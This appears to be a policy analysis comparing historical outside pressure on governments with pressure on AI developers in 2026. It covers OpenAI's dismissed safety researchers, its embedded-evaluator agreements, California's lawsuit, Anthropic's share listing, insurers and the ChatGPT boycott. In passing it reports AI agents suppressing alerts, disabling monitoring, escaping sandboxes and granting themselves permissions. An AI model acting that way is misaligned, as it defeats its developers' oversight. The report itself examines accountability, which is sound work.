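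The three researchers deny breaking any rules. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but that "talking to METR" was his job. He had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during their six days on site, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests. The company replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information the three had shared (Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

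Both accounts could be partly right. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still tell it things he is not allowed to share, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people whose campaigning it dislikes. The Journal reported that the three had campaigned inside OpenAI for outside scrutiny of its systems. Any messages that deleted themselves are no longer available as evidence for or against the researchers.

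The suspected leak also involved information that companies and evaluators are bound to disagree about. A new model design is a valuable trade secret, but if it hides the model's reasoning, anyone judging whether OpenAI can monitor the model needs to know about it.

OpenAI had previously tolerated a good deal of criticism. In September Balesni wrote publicly that he thought AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. Three weeks later the company dismissed them both, and said the reason was information, not opinions. That distinction matters less to outsiders than to OpenAI, because outsiders need information to oversee a company. The three dismissed employees also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals would discourage colleagues from raising concerns.

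### Help for insiders

An employee whose company asks to see a personal phone needs legal advice before answering. Donors can pay for that advice, as American grants paid for defence lawyers in Poland. A lawyer can explain which disclosures a confidentiality agreement forbids and which the law protects. If the employee is dismissed, however, the lawyer may take months to win any compensation.

Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report danger or lawbreaking to the authorities. METR is a private organisation, so an employee who would be protected for sending a document to a regulator may not be protected for sending it to METR. Employees can report to an official body through the EU AI Office's whistleblower tool, but a regulator may take longer than a specialist evaluator to understand the material and may keep it confidential.

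Open letters protect the people who sign them mainly through numbers. Sixty OpenAI employees signed letters against the Pentagon's terms for AI suppliers in early 2026, and replacing sixty people would be much harder than replacing three. But signatories can safely include only opinions and public facts. The three dismissed researchers used their open letter to urge OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. They no longer had jobs there to risk, but they could no longer see what the company was doing.

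### Promises, inquiries and an accord

Pressure on OpenAI came from several directions within four months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the Hugging Face breach |
| 26 August | METR publishes the on-site review |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into the breach |
| 12 September | Anthropic pledges to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman promises to match it |
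| 29 September | OpenAI and five other companies sign the White House Accord |
| 30 September | An official confirms that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI developers |
| October | California's attorney general serves OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's new access |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI, which announces its agreements with four evaluators the same day |

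Anthropic's pledge was part of a wider proposal in which Amodei called on the industry to slow AI progress and offered embedded evaluators as the first step. Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was broader and weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to outside assessment of their safety controls. President Trump called their commitments "morally binding", but a company that broke them would face no legal penalty. The signatories still had some reason to take the accord seriously, because the Trump administration had spent much of the year showing, in its dealings with Anthropic, how much trouble it could cause a developer.

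The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, can demand documents. Its inquiry covers the whole industry, and Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If Axios is right, the breach did not prompt the inquiry, though it may have given investigators more to ask about.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed that OpenAI had broken the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its work and by allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems. He also claimed that its testing had become a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a large number of people.

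According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. His complaint also cited OpenAI's admission in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had published technical and independent reports on the breach and strengthened its safeguards.

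IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the 80 incidents are cases of lost control that OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

The state asked for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the bill would be

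80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count far more violations, for example one for every customer the company misled. Bonta also wanted OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order that would force it to install monitoring and secure its test environments (Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026)). Such an order would change the company's conduct directly.

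The suit could also improve access. In American civil cases, each side can usually demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. OpenAI could therefore have to show Bonta's lawyers records that no evaluator had been able to see, though a judge might keep the most sensitive ones from the public.

### What the evaluators may see

The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR published a proposal for how developers should admit evaluators. METR asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about anything the company withheld. Reuters had just reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic then became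 more flexible.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, desks and internal tools. OpenAI signed agreements with four research groups (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), which it calls embedded assessors. The terms differ for each group. The table compares the two arrangements with what Altman had promised.

| | Altman's promise, September | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI's agreements, November |
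|---|---|---|---|
| Staff interviews | "Employee-like access", with no details | Staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague, except about a few protected subjects | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff it has not approved; Transluce may speak only to approved researchers |
| Internal messages | The same | Internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's risk teams | No access to Slack, the company's messaging system |
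| Code and models | The same | Broad access to systems, but not to model architecture | Some source code, training data and model versions, depending on the task |
| Redaction | Not specified | Only narrow categories fixed in advance | Apollo may have to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions |
| Publication | Not specified | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports, with limits on what it can repeat from staff |

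Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company says it will usually try to share such details when they really matter. Anthropic also keeps the six evaluators separate from METR researchers who work with it on other projects. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but cannot reveal what Anthropic removed.

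Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so inside the company, and whether OpenAI would notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

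Suppose employees tell Apollo about ten problems. If Apollo can prove four itself and OpenAI confirms another three, the report can describe seven. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm some information, but readers won't learn what the remaining three problems were. An honest company might refuse to confirm a rumour because it is false, but a company with something to hide would have the same right to refuse.

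The rule about unapproved staff worries critics more. An employee who wants to warn Apollo privately cannot have a proper conversation until Apollo has told OpenAI about the contact. After the October dismissals, few people are likely to try. OpenAI can therefore influence which employees its evaluators hear from. The Americans who inspected Soviet psychiatric hospitals in 1989 at least chose the patients they examined.

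METR's agreement with OpenAI covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can choose its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests have missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the arrangement was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had said evaluators should ideally have the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

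Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Both jobs could make OpenAI's models safer without the public learning much about how the company behaves.

METR has the best terms of any outside evaluator at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish, a stricter condition than Apollo accepted at OpenAI. A second group of evaluators will be able to publish without permission but will see less than METR, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

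### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She asked readers to imagine working at a company without Slack and being allowed to discuss its business only with approved colleagues. She considers staff interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

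Mother Jones objected that OpenAI often approves both the members of the assessment teams and the people they interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so readers have reason to check its judgments, but the published terms support this criticism.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

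This reply answers the claim that the programme is empty, but not that Altman broke his promise. OpenAI did not need an industry standard to know what its own employees can see, and Anthropic had published more generous terms a month earlier. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, gives the fairest verdict: he welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it does not meet Altman's commitment.

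More generous access does not guarantee a thorough review. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners regulators place in large banks, but Krell notes that those examiners work in teams with decades of experience. The same objection applies to Apollo's six people at OpenAI, and they have only four months.

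Both companies choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator may soften its criticism in the hope of being chosen again. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but it accepts model access and free computing credits from developers. Goodfire's position is more awkward, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which suggests some independence, though Mowshowitz thinks its new role looks much like contract work.

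Readers can check METR's record. In May 2026 it published both its original review of part of an Anthropic risk report and an updated version that took account of the company's planned changes (METR 2026). In November it published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up developing new models. Some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation, which Anthropic may not have welcomed.

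### What moved OpenAI

OpenAI let METR and Redwood in after the breach, weeks before the Senate inquiry, the accord or any promise from Anthropic, so none of these can have prompted the visit. The obvious causes are the breach and the bad publicity. California's lawsuit cannot have produced the agreements that OpenAI announced the same day, because negotiating with four organisations would have taken longer. The October subpoena came early enough to have had some effect.

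Anthropic's pledge almost certainly prompted Altman's promise, which closely matched it and came soon after. The November agreements fit the promise less well than they fit the White House Accord, which called only for independent assessment of safety controls. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Mowshowitz notes that the company did not mention Altman's promise. California's demands differed from both the promise and the accord, because Bonta asked for better monitoring and safer test environments, not embedded assessors.

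Other explanations do not depend on any one of these pressures. OpenAI had worked with outside testers for years and might have given them more access anyway. It also needed to find out why its agents kept escaping, and outside specialists could help. Reuters reported that AI companies were presenting evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing down. If OpenAI admitted evaluators in the hope of avoiding stricter rules, outside pressure still mattered, but through the fear of future laws.

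Anthropic gave METR more freedom than OpenAI gave any of its assessors. Both companies signed the accord, faced the FTC's inquiry and were answering the European Commission's questions about their incidents, so these shared pressures cannot explain the difference. California's subpoena did not make OpenAI more open than Anthropic. The difference could be due to Amodei's personal stake in making embedded evaluators credible, since he had proposed them himself, or to the fact that OpenAI was negotiating soon after a suspected leak.

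We cannot tell how much the bad publicity, the Senate and FTC inquiries, the subpoena and the accord each influenced the November agreements. All of them came within four months, and each gave OpenAI a reason to show that outsiders were checking its work. OpenAI cited the accord, but this is weak evidence of the accord's influence because the company had good reason to tell the White House that it was working. The dismissed researchers' letter suggests that some insiders already doubted whether OpenAI would keep its promise on outside monitors, but it isn't evidence of why managers later chose the terms they did. If California's case goes ahead, the managers' emails about those terms may become evidence.

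## What the cases share and how far each lever reaches AI developers

The eight cases differ in what outsiders asked for and in how badly the target needed those outsiders. The last column of the table rates the strength of the evidence that pressure caused the change, regardless of the change's size.

| Case | Levers | Main demand | Target's dependence on the sender | Access | Conduct | Control | Causal evidence |
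|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio to the Soviet bloc | Information | None made of the governments | Low | Moscow bureau in 1991 | Livelier state news | No clear effect | Good for some audience effects, weak for political change |
| Poland | Money, recognition, sanctions | Free prisoners, talk to Solidarity | High for credit, with some Soviet help | Little | Amnesty in 1986 | Passed to Solidarity in 1989 | Fair for Solidarity's survival, weak for the change of government |
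| Soviet psychiatry | Exclusion | Admit and end the abuse | Low until Gorbachev wanted Western ties | One inspection | Some releases, an acknowledgement | Almost unchanged | Good for the acknowledgement, weak for the inspection |
| South Africa | Embargoes, credit, divestment, boycotts | End apartheid | High for credit, lower for trade | Not a main demand | Apartheid ended | Passed to the ANC in 1994 | Fair for credit, weak for trade sanctions and share sales |
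| Chinese audit files | Threat of delisting | Complete inspection | High for the listed companies | Complete in the 2022 test | Some audit firms punished | Unchanged | Good, but nothing from inside the government |
| National blocks and EU powers | Market access | Safer products, answers about incidents | Moderate | Documents and two models to test | ChatGPT changed for Italy | Unchanged | Good for Italy, too early for the EU |
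| US government and Anthropic | Lost business, export order | Drop two limits; stop foreign access to two models | Moderate, plus a legal duty in June | Not sought | Refused, then complied | Unchanged | Good, from court records and public statements |
| OpenAI | Publicity, investigations, a rival's example | Outside scrutiny, freedom for staff to speak | Low for any one critic | Four evaluator groups, with limits | Exit terms dropped | Unchanged | Good for the exit terms, weak for the evaluators |

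Prominent cases like these cannot show how often pressure works, but they are useful for comparing the conditions under which targets gave way.

### Patterns and exceptions

Outsiders got the fullest access when they asked for something they could check and offered relief in return for exactly that. The American audit law did this, and so did the World Psychiatric Association in Athens when it made an acknowledgement a condition of readmission. South Africa's banks never said which reforms they wanted and secured little. OpenAI fits this pattern least, since it let in METR and Redwood after the Hugging Face breach even though nobody had set a condition.

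Targets also tended to concede more to senders they could not replace. South Africa found new buyers for its coal more easily than new lenders. Anthropic is the exception. In February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's terms even though it expected to lose several billion dollars, because it valued the two limits more than the business.

Governments made many of the concessions when they already had little to lose by making them. Poland freed its prisoners once the underground looked weak, and Moscow admitted the American psychiatrists when it wanted better relations with the West. China's decision on the audit files is harder to explain this way, because the main thing that had changed was the penalty.

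Control passed to new people in Poland and South Africa, where a large movement was ready to take over and Soviet power was receding. Bulgaria fits this pattern least, because its communists also lost their monopoly on power despite facing little organised opposition. None of the three AI cases involved a serious attempt to replace a company's leaders.

### Information: what only insiders know

Radio Liberty gave its listeners news that their government had censored. Employees of an AI company can already read anything the press prints about their employer, so they learn little from one more article about the dangers of AI. In this case, outsiders lack the information they need about what a developer has seen in its own tests and incident records, and staff are the people most likely to tell them.

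A share listing is another source of information, because a company selling shares to the American public has to describe its risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, which described models "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions, granting themselves permissions they had not been given".

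A prospectus is still written for investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and found only a brief mention of existential risk. He thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Even a franker prospectus would not let outsiders question staff or read the incident records behind it.

### Money and support for staff

Polish activists risked prison, while AI employees mostly risk their careers and equity. Donors cannot replace these losses. Compensating 100 employees for $1 million each in lost shares would cost $100 million, about ten times what the National Endowment for Democracy spent on Poland in six years. Donors can afford lawyers and perhaps a year's salary for a few people.

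Anthropic's listing on 19 November let employees other than the founders sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day, and most existing holders will be free to sell the rest within 180 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Someone who has already sold shares has less to lose by speaking out. But a higher share price raises the value of any shares an employee has yet to earn, which is a reason to stay and keep quiet.

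In an online forum, a political organiser applied Pinckney and Trilling's research on democratic backsliding to AI companies. The organiser distinguished "breaking", or leaving publicly, from "binding", or staying to change the institution from inside. People can do either by speaking, organising or refusing to cooperate. In the research, noncooperation succeeded in 67 per cent of cases and verbal protest in 33 per cent, though the sample was small and the finding is only a correlation. The organiser concluded that an employee who objects to a project should generally stay, refuse that work and quietly win over colleagues.

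Another participant doubted that the research applies to AI employees, because they can quit and speak out much more easily than people who defy an authoritarian regime, who face violence or a nationwide blacklist. The organiser replied that the research covers elected governments, and that most people who broke with them risked their careers and friendships, as AI employees do. This is a good reply. The danger of speaking out may affect how many people do it, but it does not explain why public statements achieved so little. A stronger reason for doubt is that a government cannot easily replace its civil service, while a company can often give a refused task to someone else the same day.

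The LessWrong discussion *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* considers a bolder plan, in which employees refuse to make models more capable and let the company fire them. One critic expected a company to avoid firing an employee for refusing, and to wait for a reason that made the employee look bad. Outsiders would find it hard to judge such a case, as OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October show. The critic also pointed out that former employees have founded many AI safety non-profits, using credibility they gained inside the companies.

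Another objection to quitting appears in *Do you work at an AI lab?*, where a participant who thought AI would probably kill everyone still advised concerned staff to stay. The participant argued that their replacements would be almost as able and care far less about the risk. How convincing this is depends on the job. A company can quickly replace one of many engineers, but it would struggle if the few people who understood a training system all refused to run it.

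### Exclusion: conferences, recruits and standing

The Soviet government eventually wanted its psychiatrists back in the world association. AI developers need less from professional bodies. Their researchers build reputations and meet recruits at conferences, but a company can train and sell a model without presenting a paper. A conference could still set conditions on something companies want, for example by accepting their safety results only if outside researchers had been able to check them. A general ban on company researchers would mainly hurt individuals, including some who share the critics' concerns, and would end conversations that outsiders learn from.

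Recruits can withhold their labor, which is more valuable. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that joining a leading developer to advance its models is, by default, "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make". It also argues against joining to do only safety work, on the grounds that most of that work enables or excuses building still larger models.

If enough people with rare skills agreed not to work for a developer, it would have to slow down or offer them something. But it would also have fewer employees willing to help an evaluator or, like the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, to press for outside scrutiny.

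### Investors and share listings

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but the new shareholders got very little power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, and ordinary shareholders have the rest. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

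This arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to spend less on safety. The company warns investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or give up opportunities at their expense (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised after the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". But shareholders who wanted more safety work or wider access for evaluators could not outvote the founders either. Mowshowitz writes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them, and he regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

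The protection is meant to last. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists, the board will split into three groups serving three-year terms (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). Even with enough votes, shareholders would then need more than one annual meeting to replace most of the directors.

Selling shares in protest would also do little. Lenders to South Africa could ask for their money back within a year, but a shareholder can only sell to somebody else, and the company keeps the money it raised. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days. If it were added, funds that track the index would have to buy its shares, whatever their managers thought of its safety work.

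Investors therefore have the most influence before they hand over their money. Even then, each buyer is easy to replace when demand is strong, and Anthropic reportedly received about six times as many orders as it could fill. The company also has enough money for the near future. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Adding about $79.4 billion from the offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares gives

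131.8 + 79.4 + 26 = $237.2 billion

which is more than three times the $69.8 billion it has to pay within a year on its purchases and leases. But those commitments total $895.4 billion. If revenue falls short, Anthropic will have to go back to investors, and they could then ask for conditions.

### Chip and cloud suppliers

Nearly all of the $895.4 billion is for computing and infrastructure, which only a few companies can supply on that scale. A chip maker or cloud company that stopped supplying a developer could slow it more than any group of shareholders could.

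The suppliers have little reason to withhold chips over safety. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought the $26 billion of privately sold shares. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal. A supplier that withheld chips would lose sales and damage its own investment, and a competitor might fill the order.

Governments can press suppliers that would not act on their own. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists several ways, including limiting AI companies' access to semiconductors and disconnecting them from state-backed electricity grids. It cites a forecast that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than double their current demand. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic would have worked similarly, because it covered military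 contractors that sell computing to the company, but its purpose was to remove limits on military use.

### Insurers

An insurer that covers a dangerous activity has a reason to inspect it. Insurers often test AI systems in simulations before covering them, which Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* calls a de facto audit. They could also refuse to cover developers that lack adequate monitoring.

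Insurers have little leverage over the largest developers at present, because the cover those companies would need does not exist. Insurers who specialise in AI estimate the biggest companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which is half of one per cent of a $10 billion claim. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the insurance industry could absorb one $400 million loss, but not the thousands of linked claims that a single provider's error might cause (The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*). Large developers can also pay for most ordinary accidents themselves.

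Insurers have more influence over the businesses that use AI. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law. A company that must bear its own losses from a faulty AI agent has reason to demand better evidence of safety from the developer. It is uncertain how many companies will do so. Aon says that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither explicitly cover nor explicitly exclude them, so many customers may not know they have a gap.

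Insurance could also affect executives personally. David Sacks, a member of a new White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer might refuse to cover directors and officers because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the White House Accord. This would give executives a reason to fix problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from recording them. An insurer that wants honest records would do better to penalise companies for missing reports than for alarming ones.

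### Customers and the ChatGPT boycott

Suppose a million subscribers paying $20 a month cancel ChatGPT. OpenAI loses

1,000,000 × $20 × 12 = $240 million a year.

In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, so the boycott would cost it about 0.3 per cent of that revenue. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of boycotters, on the generous assumption that all of them had been paying.

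| People who cancel | Annual revenue lost | Share of $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | $4.1 million | 0.006% |
| 1 million | $240 million | 0.34% |
| 2.5 million | $600 million | 0.86% |
| 14.6 million | $3.5 billion | 5% |

The first and third figures come from QuitGPT, a campaign that dozens of left-leaning teenagers and people in their twenties started in late January. It had more than 17,000 sign-ups by mid-February (Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*). It later claimed about 2.5 million pledges (Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*). OpenAI was smaller then, so the same loss would have been a larger share of its revenue.

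Probably far fewer than 2.5 million people cancelled a paid subscription. A participant in the forum discussion *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that the website had several boxes to tick, only one of them for cancelling, and apparently counted anyone who ticked any box. Most of those who left had been using ChatGPT for free, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. Losing a free user can even save OpenAI money on computing, although falling user numbers may worry investors.

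The campaign mattered more for the customers it sent to Anthropic. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI signed its own deal, downloads of Claude quadrupled in ten days. Anthropic's paid subscriptions more than doubled early in the year. The company was already growing quickly, so the boycott explains only part of the increase, but some customers did reward a developer while the government was punishing it. That makes refusing slightly easier for the next company that considers it.

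A boycott can also embarrass a company when it is trying to impress others. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March, days after the company signed its Pentagon contract. Altman sought to amend the deal that same week, but some OpenAI staff were also objecting to the terms, so his decision cannot be attributed to the boycott alone. The campaign was still going in June, when OpenAI was considering a share listing (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*).

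QuitGPT's main weakness was that it asked for so much. It began by objecting to donations that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had made to a Trump fundraising group, and to the immigration service's use of a ChatGPT-based tool for screening job applicants. It later objected to the Pentagon deal as well. OpenAI could not know which concession, if any, would bring the subscribers back, and that raises q in the inequality (p − q)S > V. The historian Rutger Bregman, who promoted the campaign, argued that successful boycotts were narrow and easy to join. Cancelling ChatGPT was easy, but a narrower demand, such as private interviews between evaluators and staff, would have given OpenAI a clear way to end the boycott.

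### What makes AI developers harder to move

A developer that gives in to outside pressure alone may lose business to rivals that do not. Suppose a safety pause would cost it $2 billion in delayed sales and another $6 billion in sales to customers who switch to rivals. It would accept a $5 billion penalty rather than pause. If every developer had to pause, the cost would fall to $2 billion, and the same penalty would be enough to make it pause. Anthropic's prospectus follows this reasoning. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

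Rivalry sometimes helps oversight, because a competitor's good example can be embarrassing. Altman, for example, promised embedded evaluators after Amodei did. A developer is more likely to match a fairly small concession, such as desks and laptops for six people, than one that delays a new model.

Protection by a home government also weakens foreign pressure. Poland could turn to Moscow for trade and credit, and American developers can ask Washington to oppose European fines. Singh and Reuel describe how governments support their own AI companies with subsidies, protection from competition law and priority access to chips. This protection is unreliable, as Anthropic found twice in 2026, so a developer that defies Brussels cannot count on Washington's help.

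Outsiders also have less time with AI developers. The United States kept sanctions on Poland for five years, and the Soviet psychiatric society was out of the world association for six. A review of an AI model may be out of date within months, when the developer replaces the model. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI. If that shortens the time between models, a regulator that needs three months to obtain answers will fall further behind.

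Relocation is a smaller problem than it first appears because the largest developers also need data centres, electricity and thousands of skilled people. Anthropic would still owe most of its $895.4 billion if it registered elsewhere. But a company, unlike a state, can move its headquarters, and Singh and Reuel warn that the threat of moving could deter strict oversight in countries that depend on technology companies. They mention Singapore, whose technology industry produced 17.7 per cent of its national output in 2024.

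### What makes them easier to move

A developer has fewer ways to hold out than a government. South Africa could freeze its foreign debts and stop its citizens from moving money abroad, and it built plants to turn coal into oil. A company that defaults on its suppliers can be sued, and it cannot quickly build a replacement for TSMC's factories. Developers also need capital, which gives lenders and future shareholders a chance to set terms, but only if enough of them want the same thing.

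Courts can also obtain a company's records more easily than a foreign government's. California served OpenAI with a subpoena within three months of the Hugging Face breach, whereas the psychiatrists spent years asking Moscow for patients' files.

Staff at AI developers can also change employers. Anatoly Koryagin spent six years in prison for secretly examining Soviet dissidents, whereas an AI researcher who breaks with an employer can usually find work at another developer or a non-profit. The researcher still knows what questions to ask, even if a confidentiality agreement forbids repeating the answers.
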